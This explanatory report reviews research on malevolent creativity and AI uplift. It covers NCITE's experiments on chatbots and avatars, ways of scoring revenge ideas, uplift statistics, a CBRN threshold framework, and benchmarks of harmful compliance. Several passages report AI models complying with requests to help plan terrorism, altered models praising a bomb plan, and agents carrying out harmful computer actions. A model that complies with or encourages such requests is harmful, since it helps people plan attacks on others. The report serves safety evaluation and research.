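# Which AI capabilities raise harmful idea generation, and under what conditions

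## What harmful idea generation is, and how the question arose

Malevolent creativity is the production of ideas that are both new and meant to harm someone. *Malevolent Creativity* (Cropley, Kaufman and Cropley, 2008) introduced the concept in an account of terrorism and crime. Psychologists have since studied it mostly in ordinary people, through behaviour such as lying, bullying, cruel pranks and sabotaging colleagues. A newer question is whether artificial intelligence changes the harmful ideas such people produce. In September 2025 the National Counterterrorism Innovation, Technology, and Education Center (NCITE), a research centre at the University of Nebraska at Omaha funded by the US Department of Homeland Security, planned experiments to find out which AI capabilities most increase harmful idea generation, and under what conditions.

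The definition depends largely on intent, which separates negative creativity from malevolent creativity. An employee who finds an ingenious way to dodge office work and leaves it to colleagues shows negative creativity, because the harm is a careless by-product. Ingeniously sabotaging a colleague to win a promotion is malevolent creativity, because the harm is deliberate. The review *Generating, evaluating, endorsing, and implementing malevolent creativity* (Perchtold-Stefan, Rietzschel and Baas, 2025) uses both examples. An older definition of negative creativity, which *The Social Context of Malevolent Creativity* quotes, included the intent to harm, so some older work on "negative" creativity concerns what researchers now call malevolent creativity.

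Harmful ideation means producing ideas meant to harm someone, whether or not they are original. Someone who can think only of slashing a neighbour's tyres is engaged in it without much creativity. A tool could therefore make ideas less harmful but more original, or the reverse. Theobald, d'Amato and colleagues found a similar pattern in *AI Made Me Do It?*, an early NCITE experiment with 180 people. The groups with AI produced less harmful ideas than the group without it, but gathering information with AI was associated with more original ones.

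### From an idea to an act

*Creative, Antagonistic, and Angry?* (Perchtold-Stefan, Fink and colleagues, 2020) introduced a test that asked 105 students to think of creative revenge for everyday provocations. In one scenario, a neighbour promises money for help with renovating a flat, then claims once the work is finished that the helper made the deal up.

The cheated helper first decides what the problem is, a stage psychologists call problem construction. The process can end there without producing any harmful ideas. Although the instructions asked for harmful ideas, some participants proposed a long talk with the neighbour, wrote the job off as a good deed, or concluded that the real mistake was not getting the deal in writing. A helper who decides that the neighbour must suffer moves on to idea generation and lists ways to take revenge.

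In the next stage, idea evaluation, the helper judges, compares and improves the ideas before choosing one. This includes forecasting what would happen if the plan went ahead. Perchtold-Stefan and colleagues suggest that the judgement and the forecast can differ. For example, someone might rate burning the flat down as the most effective revenge but still expect more success from a malicious rumour, which carries far less risk. This is a guess, since almost nobody has studied how people evaluate their own harmful ideas.

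Other people, such as a friend, may also encourage the helper or object. This endorsement stage is optional, since many people take revenge without consulting anyone, but there is a little evidence that people readily approve of creative cruelty. In a pilot study by the same team, 21 participants rated 46 pairs of hostile acts, each with an ordinary and a creative version. They endorsed the creative versions more and found them funnier, while judging the physical and mental harm to be about the same. The sample was tiny, and the team has a larger study in progress.

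Finally the helper selects an idea, which is a yes-or-no decision, and either carries it out or doesn't. Researchers call the carrying-out malevolent innovation.

*Harnessing Harm* (d'Amato, Theobald and colleagues, 2025), a review by the NCITE team, discusses how AI could affect each of these stages, from problem construction to implementation planning. A chatbot might suggest ways to take revenge, rank them, fill in a missing fact or act like an approving friend. An experiment that only counts ideas will miss most of these effects.

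### Why an idea predicts so little

Most people who think of ways to take revenge say they would not act on them. Perchtold-Stefan and colleagues reexamined two earlier studies in which participants invented revenge ideas and then said whether they would carry them out. In the first study, 18.7% of 107 people said they would, compared with about 7% of 79 in the second. In the first study, the people who said no had scored higher on the test of inventing revenge ideas than those who said yes.

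A yes-or-no answer about an imaginary neighbour is weak evidence, and people have good reasons not to tell an experimenter that they would do it. But a finer measure gave similar results. Another group of researchers asked participants to invent ways of tarnishing a rival university's image, then rate how much they wanted to carry out the ideas ("implementation desire"). Across three studies, the correlation between malevolent creativity and implementation desire ranged from −0.10 to 0.29. Even at 0.29, one measure accounts for only about 8% of the variation in the other.

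People can score well on these tests for reasons that have little to do with malice. They may want to do what the experimenter asked, or enjoy taboo ideas when nothing can come of them. They may also have learned ways to cause harm by watching others. This is one explanation for a result that Perchtold-Stefan and colleagues recount, in which police officers who worked in a maximum-security prison outscored the inmates at generating harmful ideas.

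In one of the team's samples, people whose ideas were more harmful also reported somewhat more petty criminality, such as stealing (a correlation of 0.24), but total malevolent creativity did not correlate significantly with overall misconduct. People also never carry out some 70 to 90% of their creative ideas of any kind. An experiment showing that AI raises harmful ideation would therefore still be far from showing that it raises the number of attacks.

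The same gap is less reassuring if people drop ideas because they lack the knowledge or means to carry them out. Help at the later stages could then matter more than help with brainstorming. Klempner (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Extremist Capability*, argues that a lack of capability has held back mass-casualty attacks more than a lack of motivation has. In the revenge studies, however, most of the participants said they did not want to act at all, which suggests that they lacked motivation. Each explanation may apply to different people.

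### What the AI does, and what counts as help

Agentic AI pursues a goal over several steps, choosing actions and using tools with little supervision, whereas a plain chatbot replies and stops. *When AI Agents Recruit The Future of Extremist Radicalisation Online*, from RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, notes that such systems can also split up a task, keep track of context and coordinate subordinate agents. In *Next-Generation Terrorism*, d'Amato, Boira-Lopez and colleagues (2026) use a broader category that includes "reflex" agents, usually meaning systems that react to a situation by fixed rules, alongside goal-based and learning agents.

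Embodied AI senses and acts in the physical world through a robot, drone or vehicle. NCITE's *How can terrorists use AI, the metaverse, and video games* lists humanoid robots, delivery systems and driverless vehicles as examples. A system can be both embodied and agentic, such as a drone that picks its own route to a goal.

Delegation means giving an AI a goal or instruction and letting it decide or act in one's place, which changes what the human contributes. A helper cheated by a neighbour who asks a chatbot for facts still has to invent the revenge, but may not have to invent anything if he tells an agent to deal with the neighbour.

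Uplift is the difference that access to AI makes to an outcome. Researchers measure it by taking the average result of people with the AI and subtracting the average result of a control arm, a group of similar people who do the same task without it. If people with a chatbot produce three harmful ideas each on average and people in the control arm produce four, the uplift is minus one. Researchers can choose other outcomes, such as how original the ideas are or whether a plan would work, and uplift on one outcome does not imply uplift on the others.

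Some figures on AI and terrorism measure harmful compliance, which is how often a model supplies some or all of the harmful content that someone asks for. CTC Sentinel (2026), a counterterrorism journal published at West Point, carried the pilot results of a benchmark from the organisation Tech Against Terrorism. When testers prompted AI models to help prepare terrorist activity, almost a third of the responses gave what the article calls "meaningful uplift". This figure does not compare people who have AI with people who don't. The article helpfully distinguishes a model's capability, which limits what it could provide, from its safeguards, which affect how much of this it does provide. Safeguards here means the training, filters and monitoring that make an AI refuse or redirect harmful requests.

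A model can comply with a harmful request without providing uplift, such as when the user could have found the plan in an afternoon or could never carry it out. A model that refuses every harmful request can still provide uplift. For example, a user might draw on its harmless answer about local building rules to think up a malicious complaint against a neighbour.

### The question as NCITE put it

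Sam Hunter, a psychologist, and Joel Elson, who works on information systems, run the NCITE project. Their group's review, by d'Amato, Scott and colleagues (2024), linked AI to malevolent creativity in February 2024, and that August the University of Nebraska at Omaha (2024) listed a project on how AI and the metaverse shape terrorists' creative thinking. In an early experiment, Theobald and colleagues predicted that ideas people had with AI's help would be more original, of higher quality and more harmful, but the AI-assisted ideas were less harmful overall. In March 2025 Hunter and Elson (2025), in *AI-Driven Malevolent Creativity*, likewise reported that a constrained AI tool suppressed harmful ideas, and they took this as a sign that ethical safeguards work.

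If that explanation is correct, these results partly reflect refusals and are weaker evidence of how unrestricted AI affects harmful thinking.

The plan of September 2025, in NCITE's *Malevolent Creativity* (2025), turned to more capable systems, agentic and physical. Hunter and Elson set out three phases: a review of documented and potential misuse, drawing on threat reports, chat logs and court documents; controlled experiments, two of them; and exercises and workshops with the Department of Homeland Security. The experiments were to vary

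- group identity salience, or how strongly the situation makes participants think of themselves as members of a group;
- perceived justification, with the harm presented either as defence or as offence;
- the use of AI, either for retrieval (fetching outside information) or for "ideation outsourcing", where the AI does the inventing. The plan's opening paragraph also names planning as a use, but the methods leave it out.

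Research outside NCITE gives some support for the first two variables. When Perchtold-Stefan and colleagues asked 160 people what would make them act on their revenge ideas, they rated harm to friends or family highest (4.11 out of 5) and a threat to their view of the world lowest (2.43). These are people's predictions about their own behavior, but they are consistent with the idea that people restrain themselves less when defending their own side.

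Hunter and Elson expected access to agentic or physical AI to increase malevolent ideation, and to make the harmful ideas more novel, compared with controls, if there were strong group cues and a sense of justification, whether defensive or offensive. They did not predict that AI would do this on its own. They also expected outsourcing and fact-finding to have "different risk profiles", but did not say which would be worse, so almost any result would fit that prediction.

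The design also doesn't fully fit the question. Hunter and Elson wanted to learn which capabilities most increase malevolent ideation, and to separate the risks of agentic systems from those of physical ones. But the AI variable in their methods is what people use AI for. Comparing fact-finding with outsourcing cannot by itself show whether a planning agent or a robot increases malevolent ideation more.

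By August 2026 the project had a new subtitle, "The Varied Use of Artificial Intelligence as an Emerging Threat", and was among the 17 projects that NCITE (2026) announced for its seventh research year. The experiments had also changed. On the project page, NCITE describes a two-by-two design that crosses the type of AI (censored or uncensored) with the type of task (malevolent or neutral), along with an analysis of the prompts that participants write. A censored model has safeguards, while an uncensored model is built or altered not to refuse harmful requests, although NCITE (2026) distinguishes uncensored models, which are less likely to refuse, from "abliterated" ones, which have no guardrails left.

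The neutral task controls for the possibility that an uncensored model is a better or worse brainstorming partner in general. If its users produce more ideas on both tasks, the advantage has little to do with harm. If the two models differ only on the malevolent task, the missing refusals are the more likely explanation. But all four combinations include an AI, so the design, as NCITE describes it, cannot show uplift over working without one.

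A second experiment varies the AI's apparent personality along three traits: agreeableness (roughly, warmth and cooperation), openness (curiosity and imagination) and conscientiousness (order and care). Hunter explained why personality might matter in WYSU's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026), an NPR report. He described the "bubbly persona" of some altered models, which call a plan to build a bomb a great idea, and worried about its effect on someone with no other social connection. In the stage model this is endorsement, with the chatbot acting as the friend who encourages the helper.

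The later plan also includes a review of embodied systems and a case study of "novel threat bias", the failure of threat assessors to take unfamiliar attack methods seriously. It drops group identity and the choice between defence and offence from the experiments.

Most of what NCITE had published by December 2026 concerns agents. In *Next-Generation Terrorism*, d'Amato, Boira-Lopez and colleagues (2025) collected cases of malicious use and judged that such use was still rare, and they kept that view in the revised edition of May 2026. In June, d'Amato, Theobald and colleagues (2026) published *Examining Agentic AI-Human Collaboration in Malevolent Creativity*, an empirical report on people who hand malevolent planning to an autonomous system. People's trust in the system and their willingness to act on its output depended heavily on whether it behaved as they expected. NCITE lists no results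 from the censored-or-uncensored experiment or the personality experiment, and no AI experiment on group identity and justification. The gap is unsurprising for the two newer experiments, since the year's projects were not due to start until early September.

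## How harmful ideas and AI uplift are measured

Psychologists measure harmful ideation in people in four main ways, which differ mostly in how openly they ask for harm.

The least direct measure is the alternate uses task, a standard creativity test in which people list unusual uses for an everyday object such as a brick. Researchers count the harmful answers, such as using the brick as a weapon, and some also consider how original those answers are. The advantage of this task is that people come up with harmful ideas without being asked for them. However, Perchtold-Stefan and colleagues note in their review that such answers are rare. A brick also has little to do with the situations that make people want to hurt each other. The count may partly reflect how fluent people are, since someone who can list forty uses for a brick will probably include a violent one without any ill will.

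Researchers can instead describe an open social problem and let people solve it. In one task, a close friend is getting married, and the participant is in town but doesn't want to attend the wedding. Some people will tell the truth and others will invent an elaborate lie. These tasks are closer to real life, and researchers don't ask for anything unethical, although an awkward enough situation may hint at it. Harmful answers are rarer than when researchers request them, which makes differences between groups harder to detect.

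Questionnaires are much quicker. The most widely used is the Malevolent Creativity Behavior Scale, whose 13 questions include how often people have ideas about new ways to punish others. People answer each from 0 (never) to 4 (usually). The 105 students who took the revenge test that Perchtold-Stefan and colleagues introduced in 2020 averaged 10.6 out of 52 on this scale. The scale mixes having ideas with acting on them, and lying to simplify a problem raises the score even if the liar doesn't want to hurt anyone. Most of the questions also cover only malice, not whether the idea was new.

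The fourth method is to ask people directly for ideas about revenge. *Fast and furious* (Harris and Reiter-Palmon, 2015) was the first study to do this, and the 2020 revenge test is a longer version. Of the four methods, this one is closest to the early NCITE experiment, in which participants had to invent a prank against a rival team.

### Scoring a revenge idea

The test has four scenarios: the neighbour who won't pay, a rude classmate who spills coffee on an expensive book, a roommate who throws a party during exams, and an unfair romantic rival. In *Motivational Factors in the Typical Display of Humor and Creative Potential* (Perchtold-Stefan, Fink and colleagues, 2020), participants had 30 seconds to read the scenario, 10 seconds for the instructions, and three minutes to write down as many original ways of getting back at the wrongdoer as possible. The researchers told them they could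 write down things they would never do, because people tend to hold back when they worry about looking bad.

People wrote about 18 ideas each, and four raters then read every idea. The raters first decided whether each idea was harmful, and 91.2% were. They rated the harmful ones from 1 to 4 for harmfulness, where talking badly about the wrongdoer got a 1 and framing him for a crime got a 4. They also rated originality from 1 (not original) to 4 (very original), and the researchers averaged each rating across the four raters.

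The main result is a composite:

malevolent creativity = the number of ideas that are at least slightly harmful and have an average originality of 2 or more

Suppose someone writes six ideas about the neighbour, and four of them are harmful. If three of those four reach an originality of 2, the composite for that scenario is 3. Over the four scenarios, the students produced 16.4 harmful ideas on average, but their composite averaged 5.4 because most of their harmful ideas were not very original.

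The raters agreed well. The intraclass correlation, the usual measure of agreement, was 0.98 for which ideas were harmful, 0.91 for originality and 0.88 for the degree of harm, where 1 is perfect agreement. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a set of 33 recommendations for experiments on how AI access affects people, suggests a minimum of about 0.70. But raters who rank ideas in the same order can still be strict or lenient as a group. A panel that scored every idea half a point lower would put many of them below the cut-off of 2, so composites from different laboratories are hard to compare.

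The composite also doesn't measure how severe the harm is. A strange but mild rumour adds one point, and so does an inventive plan to have someone beaten up. If AI made people's revenge more inventive but less harmful, the composite would go up, so it is important to also report harmfulness and originality separately, as the Graz team does.

Rating thousands of ideas by hand is slow, so researchers have started to automate it. One approach treats an idea as original if few other people had it. In *MUSERAG*, Bangash, Veera and colleagues (2025) used a language model to group different wordings of the same idea, then scored each idea by how rare its group was. Across five datasets with 16,294 ideas from 1,143 people, the participants' scores correlated at 0.89 with scores from human sorting.

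When people use AI, an idea can be rated as original without being rare. If a chatbot gives the same clever suggestion to 30 out of 100 people, a rater who reads each copy in isolation may call it very original every time, while a method that counts repeats would mark it as common. The right measure depends on the question. Repeats don't matter, for example, if the question is how a trick would affect a victim who has never seen it before.

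Researchers can also ask a language model to rate originality. But in an experiment on AI, some of the ideas will contain text that a language model wrote, and it is unclear how well automatic raters handle such text. *The Effect of Idea Elaboration on the Automatic Assessment of Idea Originality* (2026) tests this by comparing three automatic raters, including ChatGPT-4o, with human raters on answers to the alternate uses task from both people and ChatGPT-4o. Until similar checks exist for revenge ideas, human raters who don't know which ideas had AI help are the safer choice.

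### What a high score means

Revenge tests and questionnaires don't seem to measure the same thing, because people who score high on one are only slightly more likely to score high on the other. In the studies that Perchtold-Stefan and colleagues review, the correlations run from 0.14 to 0.36, so even the highest leaves about 87% of the variation in one measure unexplained by the other. It isn't obvious which measure is at fault. People may misreport their own nastiness, or the tests may show what people can think up when asked, which could be quite different from what they think up in daily life.

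Other correlations show more clearly what the tests measure. In the 2020 sample, the composite correlated at 0.42 with antagonism (a personality trait that includes manipulativeness and deceit), at 0.36 with the number of ideas people had on an ordinary creativity test, and at 0.30 with how angry they were when they arrived. Each explained some variation that the others didn't, and Perchtold-Stefan and colleagues calculate that together they explained 28%. So the test measures hostility, but it also measures how quickly people come up with ideas of any kind. AI is good at supplying ideas quickly, so experiments on it need a neutral task for comparison, like the one in NCITE's plan.

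Participants who want to please the experimenter can also raise the composite score, because they write more ideas and some of the extra ones will be original, even if they are no more harmful than the rest.

Participants' eagerness to do the task matters less in an experiment on AI than in a study of personality. Both arms receive the same instructions, and random assignment spreads eager participants roughly evenly between them, so most of the effect of eagerness cancels out when researchers subtract one arm's average from the other's. It doesn't cancel out if the AI changes how eager people are. For example, a chatbot's refusal may make participants feel that they are doing something wrong, and a cheerful answer may reassure them that the task is fine. Such changes could be part of how AI affects harmful ideation outside the laboratory, though some researchers would consider them a nuisance.

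Random assignment also can't correct for the fact that everyone in the experiment was told to think of something harmful, so the result only shows how AI changes people's answers to that request. One of the unprompted tests would better measure whether AI makes people think of harm when nobody has asked, but it would need a large sample because few answers would be harmful.

### Uplift as a difference

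For any of these outcomes, the basic calculation is the subtraction introduced earlier:

uplift = average with AI − average in the control arm

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* points out that "uplift" implies an improvement to many readers. OpenAI has also used the word for the difference between two versions of a model, with no human participants. In this report, uplift can be negative.

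A raw difference is hard to compare across studies, since 0.2 points is more on a four-point scale than on an eleven-point one. Researchers therefore also divide it by the standard deviation, which measures how much people within the same arm differ from one another:

standardised uplift (Cohen's *d*) = uplift ÷ pooled standard deviation

"Pooled" means that the standard deviation combines the two arms. With small samples, *d* is slightly too large on average, and a variant called Hedges' *g* corrects for this. The guidelines recommend reporting both the raw and the standardised difference, each with a 95% confidence interval (roughly, the range of true values that fit the data).

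All the numbers in this example are invented. Two hundred people think up revenge ideas. Half of them read a version of the scenario in which the wrongdoer made an honest mistake (the calm version), and half read one in which he did it on purpose and laughed (the provoking version). Within each half, 50 people have a chatbot and 50 don't. Raters score the ideas from 1 to 4, and the standard deviation is 0.4 in every group, which is close to the real figure in the 2020 sample.

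| Scenario | Rating | With AI | Control arm | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calm | Originality | 2.2 | 1.9 | +0.3 |
| Calm | Harmfulness | 1.9 | 2.1 | −0.2 |
| Provoking | Originality | 2.3 | 2.0 | +0.3 |
| Provoking | Harmfulness | 2.6 | 2.5 | +0.1 |

In the calm scenario, AI raises originality by 0.3 points (confidence interval 0.14 to 0.46; *d* = 0.75) and lowers harmfulness by 0.2 points (confidence interval −0.36 to −0.04; *d* = −0.5). It probably increases malevolent creativity on the composite measure, because more ideas would reach an originality of 2 and nearly all of them would still be slightly harmful. Someone who looked only at the harm ratings would conclude the opposite, so reporting only one of these results would be misleading.

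To find out whether provocation changes what the AI does, researchers take a difference of differences:

change in uplift = uplift when provoked − uplift when calm

The difference is 0.1 − (−0.2) = 0.3 for harmfulness, with an interval from about 0.08 to 0.52, and zero for originality. The provoking scenario also makes people without AI nastier (2.5 instead of 2.1), but the subtraction removes this effect, which has nothing to do with AI.

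In this example, the change in uplift is fairly clear, but the uplift of 0.1 among provoked people is not, since its interval runs from −0.06 to 0.26. The data would show that provocation weakens the AI's calming effect, but not that AI makes provoked people more harmful. Researchers also commonly make the mistake of testing the two groups separately, finding a significant effect in only one, and concluding that the groups differ. The guidelines advise testing the difference of differences directly.

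Harris and Reiter-Palmon found that people with more unconscious aggression who also plan less before acting were more likely to be malevolently creative in provoking situations. An average over all participants and situations could easily hide this effect. Similarly, if AI matters mainly for a few people in a particular mood, comparing a group with AI to a group without it may show an uplift close to zero.

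Estimating a conditional effect as precisely as a simple uplift takes about four times as many people, because the estimate combines the errors of four averages instead of two and, in a sample of the same size, each average comes from half as many people. The guidelines also recommend a strict significance level of 0.005 for new claims about AI, and planning for effects of 0.3 to 0.4 standard deviations. In the invented example, only the originality result would meet the 0.005 level. At that level, an 80% chance of detecting a simple uplift of 0.4 standard deviations requires about 170 people in each of two groups, and the same chance of detecting a change in uplift of that size requires about 1,300 people in total. The three groups in Theobald and colleagues' experiment had 47, 64 and 69 people.

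*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), a pilot in which volunteers followed a laboratory protocol, argues that formal hypothesis testing makes no sense for uplift studies because the context varies too much. It recommends describing in detail where people got stuck and what the AI did about it. That seems reasonable for a laboratory study with a handful of volunteers, but it is less convincing for studies of revenge ideas, which hundreds of people can produce online in 15 minutes. The pilot also recommends that researchers first decide what kind of person they are worried about and what that person is trying to do, and then choose an outcome to match. This advice applies to both kinds of study.

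### Compared with what?

Measured uplift depends on what the control group could use. Suppose (again with invented numbers) that experts rate plans at 4.0 out of 10 when people write them with only a notebook, 5.0 with a search engine, 5.8 with last year's chatbot and 6.0 with a new chatbot. The new chatbot's uplift can then be correctly reported as 2.0 over the notebook, 1.0 over the search engine or 0.2 over last year's chatbot.

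Comparing AI with no tool at all measures the total effect of having AI. NCITE used this baseline in its early experiment, where the control arm had a digital notebook. The baseline is sensible for learning how AI changes people's thinking, but almost nobody plans with only a notebook today. It can also introduce an irrelevant difference between the groups. The notebook group could spend their five minutes brainstorming while the others questioned a chatbot or an avatar, so any gap might partly come from the extra practice. One remedy in the guidelines is to give the control arm the same interface with the AI features switched off.

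An internet-only baseline is better for estimating what AI adds to the information people can already find, and it is common in studies of biological and chemical weapons. It used to be easy to set up. However, as *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for such studies, points out, search engines now include AI answers and many web pages contain AI-written text, so a control group with internet access is also exposed to some AI. Anthropic has addressed this by defining its baseline as "2023 level online resources". This makes the comparison cleaner, but the baseline no longer matches the internet people use today.

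A third option is to compare a new AI with one that people can already use. This helps a company decide whether to release a model, because people will still have the older ones if it doesn't. This kind of comparison can also be used to measure the effect of safeguards, as in NCITE's planned comparison of censored and uncensored models.

Uplift studies can miss a gradual rise in risk if each one compares a new model only with the previous one. If each model adds 0.2 points to the last, every study will find a small uplift, but after ten releases people will be 2 points better at planning harm. One of the 16 uplift researchers interviewed for *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) called this the "boiling frog" problem. To avoid it, the paper distinguishes the control condition, which is whatever the comparison group in a given study has, from the baseline, which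 is a reference point for comparing results between studies and over time. A company could compare its new model with its current one and still report the new model's uplift over a fixed baseline.

Control participants also cheat. They can get a chatbot much more easily than they could get the drug in a drug trial, as one interviewee remarked. If a fifth of the control arm secretly uses an equally good AI, a true uplift of 0.5 will be measured as 0.4. To address this, researchers have tried restricted laptops, monitoring, and an amnesty at the end in which people can admit to cheating without losing their payment. The AI model can also change during the study. One researcher saw the same model start refusing far more requests after an unannounced update. This would be particularly damaging in an experiment on harmful ideas, because refusals are one of the main explanations for its results.

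Participants also always know whether they have an AI, although researchers can hide this from the raters. Those who have one may try harder because they expect it to help, or they may leave the thinking to it.

### Scoring plans against a threshold

Revenge tests produce one-line ideas. To judge whether someone could carry out a plan, researchers need experts, a detailed rubric and a way to decide how much uplift is too much. In July 2026, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, a team mostly from Amazon, proposed a method that includes all three for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*. They tested it on 527 people with little or no training in the relevant science.

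The researchers gave each participant a type of weapon, a target, a budget and a page about the attacker they were to play, and the participants worked out the rest. In the stage model, the idea already existed, so the study measured help with planning. The researchers didn't score originality, so a plan copied from an old attack could have received top marks.

The framework uses three groups. One plans on the first day without the AI and revises its plan with the AI on the second. Another only plans without the AI, and a third only plans with it. People without the AI have an ordinary search engine. From this Gupta and colleagues calculate two kinds of uplift:

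- generative uplift, by comparing the plans people wrote with AI from the start with all the first-day plans written without it;
- revisionist uplift, by comparing people's revised plans with their own earlier ones.

Four to six experts score each plan without knowing whether AI was involved. For each stage, technical experts rate accuracy and completeness on 11-point scales and estimate the chance of success from 0 to 100%. Operational experts, who know about terrorism or organised crime, estimate the chances of avoiding the police and of carrying out the non-scientific parts. Both groups judge whether the plan as a whole would work. If two scores are at least 3 points or 30 percentage points apart, another expert gives an opinion.

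The AI crosses the threshold for "material uplift" if the improvement on at least one of these measures is statistically significant and at least 10% of the measure's range, which is about one point on the 11-point scales or 10 percentage points on the estimates of success. Both conditions must hold for generative and for revisionist uplift. The significance test, which the team makes stricter to account for the many measures, reduces the risk of counting a chance result as uplift. The 10% rule excludes differences that are real but too small to matter.

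Setting the rule in advance is much better than letting a company look at its results and decide whether they seem worrying. But the revisionist comparison lacks a control group that revises its plan without the AI. Most people would improve a plan given a second day, so the difference between the two days combines the AI's help with the benefit of a second attempt. A group that revised with only a search engine would have separated the two effects. Requiring generative uplift as well gives some protection, because that comparison has a proper control group. But it also means an AI that was very helpful for writing plans and useless for revising them could stay below the threshold.

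The team adds other checks on the AI's contribution. Experts judge whether its instructions are as good as those of an experienced teacher with a doctorate, and 10% of the sampled conversations must reach that standard. A keyword search looks for scientific instructions, with a threshold of 70%. This check is rather weak because one reply with a word like "steps" and a word like "gram" is enough, so a bread recipe would pass. The team also compares the experts' estimates of success with how often real attempts have succeeded.

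Separating these checks from uplift was important because, in the team's trial, the AI met the standard for expert instruction in all four weapon types but provided material uplift in only one.

Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that their experts had to guess, because nobody can ethically carry out the plans. They also expect to recalibrate the thresholds as AI improves. The 10% threshold is itself a judgement call. A rise from 1% to 6% in the chance that an attack succeeds would be alarming, but it would fall below that threshold.

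### Scoring what a model writes

The cheapest tests involve no human participants. Researchers send a model a list of harmful requests and score its replies. These scores measure the model's compliance, not uplift.

Many tests label each reply safe or unsafe. Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026) found these two labels too crude because models often comply in part. Their paper, *Relevance as a Vulnerability*, studies how fetching web pages affects a model's safety. It scores harmfulness from 1 (a safe refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and reports the average score and the share of replies that scored 3 or more.

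The average score and the share of scores above the cut-off are both useful. A model that partly complies with every request, scoring 3 each time, has the same average as one that refuses half of the requests and fully complies with the rest. The share above the cut-off is 100% for the first model and 50% for the second, but the second is probably more dangerous because someone can keep asking until it gives a complete answer.

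Nawal and colleagues had thousands of replies to score, so they used another model, GPT-4o, as the judge. To check its scores, they had two people rescore 400 replies. Cohen's kappa, the usual measure of agreement here, is 0 when raters agree no more than by chance and 1 when they always agree. It was 0.74 between GPT-4o and the humans and 0.79 between the two humans, so GPT-4o agreed with people almost as much as they agreed with each other. It also showed no sign of being systematically harsher or more lenient.

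The researchers also had a second model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, rescore about 800 replies, and the agreement was even higher, at 0.889. This is less reassuring than it looks, because two language models may agree because of shared biases, such as favoring long and confident answers. Nawal and colleagues treat the scores as a way to compare conditions and warn against reading them as an exact measure of harm. A rise from 1.8 to 2.7 under the same judge is meaningful, even though an average of 2.7 has no obvious meaning by itself.

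None of this shows whether a harmful answer would work. A judge can give a 5 to a reply that complies eagerly but gets the facts wrong. The expert rubric for plans assesses accuracy, but it costs much more to use.

Researchers can score AI agents that click and type on a computer by how often they carry out a harmful action, rather than by the text they produce. A low rate may simply mean that the agent does very little, so *SEAM* (2026) pairs harmful tasks with matching harmless ones. Five configurations of proprietary models carried out the harmful action at most 3.6% of the time, but three of them completed only 24 to 66% of the harmless tasks, so some of the apparent safety was just failure to act. Outside these five configurations, the models tested completed more than 90% of the harmless tasks and carried out the harmful action 17.5 to 91.6% of the time.

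## Brainstorming harm with a chatbot or a talking avatar

In June 2024, Theobald and colleagues presented a poster on their experiment in which 180 people, recruited through the paid-study website Prolific, each invented a prank against a rival team. Participants answered questions about themselves, read about the fictional team, which posed a social threat, and had five minutes to gather information before describing their prank in detail.

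During those five minutes, the chatbot group (64 people) could use a tool modelled on ChatGPT. The avatar group (47) could type questions to a virtual character, which spoke its answers. The control group (69) had only a digital notebook for brainstorming. Theobald and colleagues note that realistic avatars were becoming popular, and that supporters of Islamic State had used an AI-generated presenter, with synthetic speech and lip movements, in a fake newsflash after the Crocus City Hall attack in Moscow.

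The team predicted that having AI would make the pranks more original, better and more harmful. It made the same three predictions for each of three uses of AI: gathering information, generating ideas and evaluating them. The results for these twelve predictions were mixed.

| | Originality | Quality | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Having AI rather than a notebook | no result given | no result given | lower with AI |
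| Gathering information with AI | higher | lower with the chatbot than with the avatar | higher than when generating ideas |
| Generating ideas with AI | lower than when gathering information or evaluating | lower than when gathering information | lower than when gathering information or evaluating |
| Evaluating ideas with AI | higher than when generating ideas | no result given | higher with the chatbot |

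People with only a notebook came up with more harmful pranks than people with either kind of AI, the opposite of what the team expected. Only two of the twelve predictions clearly came true: gathering information with AI was associated with more original ideas, and evaluating ideas with the chatbot was associated with more harmful ones. In their discussion, Theobald and colleagues also write that using AI to gather information or evaluate ideas made the ideas more original and more harmful than relying on it to generate them, but they list no separate result on harm for gathering information. If AI had no effect, twelve independent tests at the usual 5% significance level would have a 46% chance of producing at least one false positive. These tests overlap, so the true figure is different, but Theobald and colleagues don't mention correcting for the number of tests.

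Some of the paper's conclusions also go beyond its results. It says that publicly available AI "prevented harmful ideation", but a lower average does not mean that the harmful ideas disappeared. It also concludes that AI is not more creative than people and cannot replace human creativity, but the experiment could not test this because it had no group in which the AI invented the prank alone.

### How the results fit together

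People with AI had less harmful ideas overall than people without it, while using the chatbot for evaluation was associated with more harmful ideas. Both results can hold because the second probably compares only people who had AI.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that harm ratings average 2.5 in the notebook group. In the chatbot group, 20 people ask the chatbot to evaluate their ideas and average 2.4, while the other 44 average 1.8. The chatbot group as a whole then averages about 2.0, well below the notebook group, even though the ideas of the 20 who asked for evaluation were clearly more harmful than those of the other 44.

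Numbers like these have two possible explanations. Evaluation may have made the ideas more harmful, for example because the chatbot pointed out that a prank was too weak. Or the 20 people may have been nastier from the start, and more likely to want an opinion on their ideas for that reason. If they would have averaged 2.9 with a notebook and the others 2.3, then the chatbot lowered harm by half a point in both groups, and evaluation caused none of the extra harm.

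We can't choose between these explanations without knowing whether the researchers told people how to use the AI or let them decide. Theobald and colleagues don't make this clear. Their description of the method mentions only the three groups (avatar, chatbot and notebook), which suggests that people decided how to use the AI. But they also refer to an "idea generation condition", which sounds like something the researchers assigned.

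If people chose how to use the AI, the link between gathering information and originality has the same weakness, because curious people may both ask more questions and have more original ideas. James Kaufman, one of the psychologists who introduced the concept of malevolent creativity, found a related pattern in ordinary creativity. People who were more creative without AI also tended to do better with it, he explained in UConn Today's *Neag School Researcher Finds That Human Creativity Still Matters* (2026). Differences between people who use AI in different ways may therefore partly reflect differences that existed before they used it.

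If the researchers assigned the uses, the comparisons are fairer, but dividing the chatbot group evenly among three uses would leave only about 21 people in each. With groups that small, the study could reliably detect only very large differences, of about 0.9 standard deviations or more.

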